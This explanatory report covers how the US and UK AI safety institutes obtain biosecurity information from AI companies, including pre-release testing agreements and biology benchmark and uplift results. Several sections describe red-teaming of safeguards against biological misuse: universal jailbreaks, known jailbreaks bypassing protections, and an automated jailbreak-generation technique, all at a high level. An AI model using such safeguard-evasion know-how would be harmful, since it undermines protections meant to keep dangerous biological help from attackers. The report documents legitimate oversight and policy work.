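# US and UK AI safety institutes as channels for AI companies' biosecurity information

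## The two institutes and their agreements with AI companies

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, often before their public release. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US body is a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement science and technical standards. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let these bodies test their models under voluntary agreements.

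Among other dangers, the testers examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and how well its safeguards work. These safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. Biosecurity information is what a company knows about its models' ability to help cause biological harm, the safeguards against this, and attempts at such misuse.

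Both bodies have changed their names since their founding, the American one twice.

| Body | Name | From |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 |
| UK institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | 14 February 2025 |
| US center | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2023, formally set up February 2024 |
| US center | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
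| US center | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |

### Why a government wants the information

A company and a government each hold part of the information needed to judge a model's biological risk. The company can run the model with the safeguards switched off and see what users ask for. The government has classified knowledge of biological weapons, including which steps are hard and therefore which advice would help an attacker most. Testers try to estimate uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with working without it. Someone who does not know which steps are hard can learn little about uplift from a fluent answer about a pathogen.

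The UK government based its case for an institute partly on the argument that only governments can run evaluations on national-security matters, because such tests need "access to very sensitive knowledge" (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). Microsoft makes the same argument in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, describing the necessary expertise as "uniquely held" by bodies like the two institutes and the agencies they work with.

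In 2023, most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that had built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Developers had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew, and competition law and concerns about intellectual property limited what they could tell one another. The UK government suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" between them.

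The US and UK both began by asking AI companies to share information voluntarily. A government could also mandate access by legally requiring companies to let it, or an assessor it appoints, test their models or see safety information.

### The UK institute and its access

The UK institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating, at a pace that Sunak recalled "was surprising even to them". Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* reports that the government started its AI taskforce in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair in June. On 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park,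 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its job was to test new types of frontier AI (the most advanced models of the day) before and after their release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

The promise of access came out of the same summit and had no statutory basis. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against national-security, safety and societal risks. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

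The summit statement gave governments a role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries". Other governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens wherever companies deploy those models. Most of the companies taking part were American, so the British institute spends much of its time on models from abroad. It can test them before release only while their makers are willing.

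The UK institute has little formal power. The UK government said in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. Information-sharing with companies would be voluntary. The institute's plans included biology from the beginning. The first of its four evaluation priorities was "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as helping with biological or chemical science. Another priority was how well safeguards withstand people trying to break them. Testers study this by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave.

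Pre-deployment access lets a government body test a model before its public release. The AI Security Institute lists the start of such testing among its achievements between October 2023 and early February 2024. In the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment access, but did not say which companies had provided what. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in August that the AI Security Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June.

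In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change made biological risk more central to its public mission, though Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported that the department's first example of a serious risk was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

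Kyle announced a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with Anthropic at the same time. An MOU is a written agreement on cooperation that is normally not legally binding. DIGIT reported that this one mainly covered how the public sector could use advanced AI responsibly. Anthropic already had a testing relationship with the institute before the memorandum, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said alongside the announcement that it would continue to work with the institute on evaluating AI capabilities.

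Later announcements show the same mixture of formal research agreements and continuing, less formal access:

- In September 2025 the institute described "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Both companies had given its security researchers in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that are not public.
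- Google DeepMind signed a research MOU in December 2025, which Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, present as part of a wider collaboration with the British government. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* makes clear that the two were already testing frontier models together. The initial research areas it gives are the monitoring of models' written reasoning and AI's effect on the economy.
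- Microsoft followed in May 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* sets out work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, together with research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's own account of its British and American agreements adds that they cover collaborative testing of its frontier models.

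None of these arrangements guarantees the UK institute access to a company's next model. In September 2026, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Accounts also differ on how much information the AI Security Institute gets about how companies develop their models. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported in 2026 that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. The two statements may refer to different levels of detail. This access matters for biological risk because testers who can only question a finished model have to infer what dangerous material went into its training. The institute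 reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, enough to do a good deal of questioning.

### The August 2024 memoranda in the United States

Sunak told the Bletchley summit that Britain and the United States would each set up an institute. The American institute followed from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and NIST formally established it in February 2024. That April the two governments agreed to test models jointly and exchange staff. They would also share research findings and access to models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

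On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The parties would do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

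These public terms are only an outline. In its announcement, NIST did not say how long before release a company must hand over a model, or what counts as a major one. It did not say whether testers would get a version without safeguards, which documents would come with it, or which other agencies could see the results. It also did not explain how the government would protect trade secrets or what would happen if a company declined a request. The companies' comments to Jackson were equally general. Clark spoke of rigorous testing before widespread deployment, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, spoke of informing best practices and standards.

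The memoranda have no legal force, as Jackson noted at the time. A company that stopped supplying models under one would not be fined, but it would lose goodwill in Washington and perhaps some public trust. By contrast, SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that California's legislature was then passing, would have penalized violations. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded to the federal deal by writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level".

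### The TRAINS Taskforce

NIST's specialty is measurement, and much of the government's knowledge of weapons sits elsewhere. On 20 November 2024 the US institute therefore formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which it chairs. The founding members appear in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*:

- the Department of Defense, with the National Security Agency and the department's own digital and AI office
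- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main biomedical research agency

The ten laboratories are Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024).

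The taskforce covers chemical and biological security, nuclear and radiological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members contribute expertise and technical facilities, develop new evaluation methods together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Jessica Baweja, a psychologist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment (PNNL, 2024).

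For biosecurity, TRAINS is where AI companies' knowledge can be combined with the government's. A biologist at a national laboratory may know which laboratory step usually goes wrong, and the center can ask an unreleased model about that step. NIH was the only health agency among the taskforce's founding members, most of which came from defense, energy and homeland security. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, but NIST did not name the new ones in its updated announcement.

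### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Writing the next day, Carvao (2025) saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he promised national-security standards that would not limit innovators. However, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, included a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

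The center's list of tasks supports both readings. According to SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, CAISI became industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and collaborative research, and would help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page under the center's latest name, has a fuller list, which gives the former safety institute a role in commercial and geopolitical competition. Its tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems, looking for hidden malicious behavior in them, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

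The center kept the functions that matter most for biosecurity. It stayed at NIST, continued making voluntary agreements with developers, and kept TRAINS. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biological risk is one of the three named examples, so the narrower mission made it more prominent in the center's testing.

### The May 2026 agreements

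On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all of which had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley two and a half years earlier. The agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment after release and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST added that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs". Five leading developers now had agreements with the center. Meta and Amazon, which had also been at Bletchley, were not in the May announcement.

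NIST disclosed more about how the arrangements worked than it had in 2024. Developers often supply a version of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Testers use this version to measure the model's underlying ability, because when the ordinary version refuses a question about a pathogen, they cannot tell whether it could have answered. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The government learns more about what the models can do, and the company may make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

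The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This could remove an obstacle to testing for biological weapons risks, since a test question can reveal what the government considers dangerous. In a classified setting, officials with the right clearances can ask such questions without exposing them to the company's ordinary staff or systems. The center's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies on others, so those partners may do much of the classified work. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations were classified or how many concerned biology.

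The center took its present name in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition of the technology, as Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) pointed out. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the center's new name by 12 October, and later that month FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called the center "recently renamed". The center has kept its voluntary agreements and its biosecurity remit, but it has no permanent director and has drawn closer to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News'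 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

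## What companies disclose about biological risk, and what the tests have found

NIST and the UK institute have published little about what companies hand over under the agreements. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which appeared on the same day in September 2025. OpenAI has since added to its account in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a new model and protected it against misuse.

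Four kinds of biosecurity information matter here: the model, the design of its safeguards, the company's test results, and reports of real users attempting misuse. There is good evidence that the institutes receive models and safeguard designs. The evidence that they receive test results is patchy, and neither company describes a regular route for sending them misuse reports.

### Which information reaches the institutes

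OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government confirm that testers receive models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI gave the UK institute "helpful-only" versions, which lack certain guardrails. Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Earlier access may have been more limited. After Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the UK institute had probably received only shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have said so. The post inferred this from Anthropic's silence, but nothing Anthropic published about that test resembles the access it described a year later.

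The evidence on safeguard design is almost as good. Both companies say they supplied internal documents and unreleased prototypes, and the UK institute has confirmed this kind of access. It continued into 2026. In its July system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the institute's testers could see the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for safety. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also lists training data as shared. Neither company mentions training data, and the claim is doubtful because The New York Times later reported that the institute's researchers are not told how the top models are trained.

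It is harder to tell whether the institutes receive companies' own test results. Anthropic gave the testers its "safeguards reports" and a record of known weaknesses. OpenAI does not list its own test results among the material it supplied in 2025. It publishes many biology scores, but the safeguards chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) only summarizes a longer internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI describes that report as a basis for its release decision and does not mention sharing it with any government. It also showed detailed attack scenarios to "select trusted third parties", whom it did not name.

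Neither company's list includes reports of real misuse. OpenAI describes its enforcement for GPT-6 Astra as an internal process. Monitoring systems flag an account, an automated review and sometimes a manual one follow, and OpenAI may then restrict, suspend or ban the user. OpenAI adds some conversations from its investigations to its internal test sets, so misuse does shape the safeguards that the institutes later examine. But OpenAI describes no step for telling either institute about a suspicious account or how many such accounts it has found.

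A confidential channel to the institutes may exist, and a company could also take a dangerous case to the police or an intelligence agency. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents. The lack of a known channel to the institutes still matters, because tests can only show what an attacker might get from a model. Evidence that people are trying, and of which steps they ask about, comes from users' accounts, which only the company sees.

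### One project from access to repair

The fullest public record of the testing process concerns two OpenAI products: ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for its user, and GPT-5. OpenAI released them in July and August 2025. In May, the UK institute began testing their safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says that it supplied:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
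- versions of the models with certain guardrails removed
- its internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of its safety monitors
- configurations with some protections switched off, so that testers could examine one layer at a time.

The institute's team included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of getting a model to answer many different forbidden requests. They also tested the whole product, because it can have gaps even if the model reliably refuses such requests. OpenAI disabled its account bans for the testers, so they could keep trying when an ordinary attacker might have lost access.

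In this project, the government's biology experts were on the testing team. OpenAI's account includes no comments on GPT-5 from the US agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce. The US center's reported work on ChatGPT Agent that summer was on cybersecurity. The center found two flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. OpenAI says the center had also been evaluating its models' chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but gives no results.

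The British testers and OpenAI's engineers met roughly once a week. The testers reported a weakness, OpenAI changed the system, sometimes building a special configuration for the next round, and the testers tried again. In all, the testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded mainly by changing the product's engineering, correcting how the system enforced its policies, and retraining some of its classifiers, the smaller models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Some fixes closed configuration gaps that could let harmful material pass without triggering moderation. OpenAI did not say how many reports led to each kind of fix, how serious the reported weaknesses were, or whether any remained.

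According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak against the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary user doing the same would probably have been banned before finishing. The safeguards could still be broken, however, and stopping an attacker through bans depends on the company noticing the flags and on the attacker not opening new accounts.

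The public summary came out in September, after both products were on sale. The AI Security Institute's own short post confirmed the access and referred readers to the companies' accounts for the rest. There is therefore only OpenAI's account of how many weaknesses there were and how well they were repaired.

Anthropic describes similar work with both institutes. The institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them models, documents and live classifier scores, so testers could see how close each attempt had come to detection. At critical times the teams were in contact every day.

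The testers found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, and the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Anthropic gives no total comparable to OpenAI's "more than a dozen", and it does not separate biological misuse from other kinds. But the UK institute later named these classifiers among the measures that had improved protection against biological misuse.

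Both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success, but they disclosed failures that their own testing had missed. Anthropic's redesign was also an expensive response to a finding it was not required to act on.

### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet test of 2024

The US and UK institutes' first joint pre-release test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched on 22 October 2024. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch and published a technical report in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The report is still unusually detailed about its methods.

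For biology, the US team used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. LAB-Bench includes a human baseline from PhD-level biologists who answered the same questions. The team chose five of the eight question sets and let the model use programming tools for biology on the two where the human experts had also had tools.

| Question set | Questions | Subject | Claude compared with experts |
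|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better, with tools |
| TableQA | 244 | Tables in research papers | Similar |
| FigQA | 181 | Figures in research papers | Significantly weaker |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Correcting laboratory protocols | Significantly weaker |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Multi-step DNA cloning | Significantly weaker, with tools |

The institutes showed the accuracy scores in a bar chart without exact percentages. The experts had been allowed to skip questions, while the model had to answer, so the US team made the comparison fair by scoring each skipped question at the accuracy of a random guess.

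The most important result was that tools raised Claude's performance on sequence questions from well below the experts' to slightly above it. The tools had no clear effect on cloning questions, though 33 questions are too few to reveal a small one. Testing the model without tools would have missed the improvement on sequence questions, and real users often have similar tools.

US AISI and UK AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most of the US team's cases. The UK team also routinely got past them. Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails* said the findings on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions". The concern about biology depends on a further inference, because the US team tested ordinary research skills and deliberately left out knowledge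 of biological weapons. The UK institute ran its own biology tests but withheld the results.

These scores are now out of date. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that a later Claude model exceeded the expert baseline on cloning, one of the tasks where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen short.

### Biology results since then

Until late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. That December it published combined findings on more than 30 systems in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

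The institute's own biology test has more than 280 open-ended questions, which are harder to guess than multiple choice. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. The best models scored well below that in 2022, models passed it in early 2024, and by 2025 the leading models scored up to about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had failed, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also passed experts for the first time at troubleshooting from photographs of laboratory work. They still struggled to complete one type of DNA design from start to finish.

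The institute also came closer to measuring uplift by asking people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery, a virology procedure. Those using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that just over half of the AI group did. In separate internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding could partly be because the people who asked more questions tried harder.

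The newest detailed scores come from OpenAI, which classed GPT-6 Astra as "High" in biology in September 2026. OpenAI uses that label for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It based the classification partly on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, comparing the results with thresholds drawn from expert performance. Because the model refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper limit for its scores by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

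| Test | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as having passed three of the four tests. The result on laboratory know-how depends entirely on how one treats refusals, and OpenAI is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished protocols because they may have become too easy. Astra passed none of the tests for the next level, "Critical", which covers systems that could help experts design new threats or complete the whole process without people.

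The card's outside biology results come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio has recorded on it, but did no better than its predecessor on another test about human pathogens. The UK institute also tested Astra before release, but the card's biology chapter contains no scores from the institute.

### How well the safeguards hold

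By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort required had risen. It compared attacks on the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards with a publicly known method, but more than seven hours and a new method to break the later system's, roughly 40 times as much work.

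This improvement was uneven. Basic attacks still defeated some equally recent systems, and protection against other kinds of misuse was usually weaker than in biology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were especially hard to protect because users can easily remove their trained refusals. The 40-fold figure describes only two systems and is not an industry average. It may also soon be out of date. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute announced in February 2026 an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

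In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, but these concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI reported nothing from the institute about the model's biological safeguards, so readers cannot tell whether those safeguards held, whether the institute focused on cybersecurity, or whether someone decided to keep the findings private.

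The biological safeguard figures for GPT-6 Astra again come from other sources, in this case the nonprofit SecureBio and OpenAI itself. SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the previous family. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio's earlier *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that top performers on the same test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts, so Astra may still fall short of them. In OpenAI's own testing, Astra resisted 98.2% of attacks in a set aimed at severe biological harm, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI built that set from attacks designed to defeat its older models, which exaggerates the difference.

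### What the tests cannot show

Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions, but a biological attack would require someone to obtain materials, work with their hands and recover from mistakes. US AISI and UK AISI themselves described multiple-choice tests as only a preliminary indication, and recommended studies in which people attempt practical laboratory work. The scores have since become less useful for telling which models are more dangerous because, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out, models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this field.

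The UK institute's protocol study avoids some of these problems, but a feasible written plan is still far from a finished weapon. Safeguard results have a similar limit. The institute counts a jailbreak as successful when the model complies with a forbidden request, which does not show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could use it.

Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Testers have a few weeks and a limited budget, while users have months to find better prompts and tools. In 2024 the institutes spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people for the same tasks, and they warned that their results might understate what the models could do. OpenAI also treats its scores as a lower bound.

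Published summaries leave out some of the most relevant findings on purpose. The UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, and its *Trends Report* does not compare named models. Between January and October 2026, it published cyber evaluations of several named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but no equivalent for biology. Its two biology posts that October instead examined whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, and whether removing dangerous material from training data protects open-weight protein models. The institute found that removing the material was effective, though further training might undo the protection. Secrecy is reasonable when a result could guide an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the institutes are finding the right things.

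Counts of evaluations, such as the more than 40 that NIST gave for the US center, are even less informative, because one evaluation may cover several dangers or none that involve biology. The center's joint assessment of the Kimi K3 model with the UK institute that July, for example, was about cyber capabilities.

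## Should access be voluntary or required by law?

The companies could have refused every test described so far. The Trump administration wants to keep testing voluntary, while Anthropic's chief executive and several biosecurity specialists want Congress to require testing and reporting. Others are more concerned with who does the testing, and would establish the US center in law or build up a body of independent assessors.

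### The case for keeping access voluntary

The Commerce Department and NIST present the US center as industry's partner in testing and research. A company that gives the center an unreleased model gets expert criticism in return, with no risk of a fine. Supporters expect companies to be more open with a partner than with a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic's openness in the 2025 testing is consistent with this, but no regulator in either country has asked for the same material, so it is unknown whether the companies would have been less open with one.

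Companies also worry about exposing confidential information. In June 2026, members of Congress published a draft bill that would require audits. The technology trade group NetChoice objected that the bill could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" at risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Another argument for voluntary access is that agreements can be changed faster than laws. A company and the center can change an agreement whenever both want to, as they did when NIST renegotiated its 2024 memoranda. A statute has to specify in advance which models it covers, usually by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's law starts at 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic's proposal for a federal law starts at 10²⁵. Neither threshold measures a model's knowledge of biology, so a small model trained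 on biological data could escape both. Even Dario Amodei, who wants a law, concedes that legislation "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The administration's main concern is that regulation would slow American companies. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national standard that would override stricter state laws. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that the proposal had no safeguards against biological risks (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). By October, President Trump's long-standing opposition to binding safety requirements seemed to be softening, according to The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). But in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg,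 *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. A large company may gain from strict rules because it can afford tests and lawyers that would ruin a small competitor. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this concern because it would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). That would spare startups, but the biggest companies could still influence what the tests measure.

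Some critics of the industry also distrust Amodei's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This is a reason not to let Amodei write the rules, and an even better reason not to rely on voluntary access, which leaves more of the decisions to the companies.

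In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but in 2026 the institute still needed the companies' consent for access.

A company can leave a voluntary arrangement, and may most want to when it has something damaging to disclose. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give two examples of companies loosening their own safety practices. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without publishing safety information, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause development in its safety policy with reporting and plans for reducing risk. Neither company withdrew from government testing in doing so, but each made the decision on its own.

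Defenders of voluntary access can reply that a company loses the government's expertise if it stops cooperating, and gives lawmakers a reason to regulate it. This may well hold for the five developers that have agreements with the US center. The argument is weaker for developers that never signed one, including most of those that build specialized biological models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review by the research group Epoch AI, which examined about 370 such models and found that fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications described any safeguards.

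### The case for a legal duty

No federal rule requires a developer to check a model for biological risk before releasing it, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). Commission member Raj Panjabi argues in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026) that governments should agree in advance on what would count as a warning sign and how they would respond.

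Panjabi's model is a decision from 2023, when H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Officials had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would be the signal to act. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unusual rise, and did not alert the president. Panjabi proposes the same discipline for AI:

| Warning sign | Response |
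|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators red-team models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers build watermarking and tracing into biological design tools |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers and automated laboratories screen more orders and equipment |

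Only the first response concerns access to models, and Panjabi says it should not depend on "voluntary company disclosures". The UK institute may already have seen something close to the first warning sign, because novices in its internal studies completed hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Whether that result counts as the warning sign is the kind of question Panjabi wants officials to settle beforehand.

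Panjabi also describes a type of disclosure that companies don't mention in their accounts of what they give the institutes. In autumn 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of biological misuse of its models and said it had banned the accounts. One user was a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Outsiders cannot tell how much the model helped or how many similar cases other companies have found. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, which the president and AI company leaders signed that autumn, does little to change this. It calls for internal monitoring and independent assessments, but it is voluntary and largely lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

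Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for a legal duty. Developers of models above certain thresholds would have to test them for biological and chemical misuse before release, keep the results, and test again after major updates. The rules could also cover smaller models with strong biological abilities, which thresholds based only on computing power would miss. Congress would give the US center authority to regulate safety testing, and officials could impose civil fines.

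The proposal would also require developers, cloud companies and research institutions to report:

- demonstrations that a model has dangerous abilities
- unauthorized access to sensitive models
- evidence of malicious biological misuse
- failures of safeguards.

The center would keep the reports in a secure database and send Congress anonymized lessons from them. For the first time, the government's testers would have a regular source of information about what users try to do with models, as well as what the models can do.

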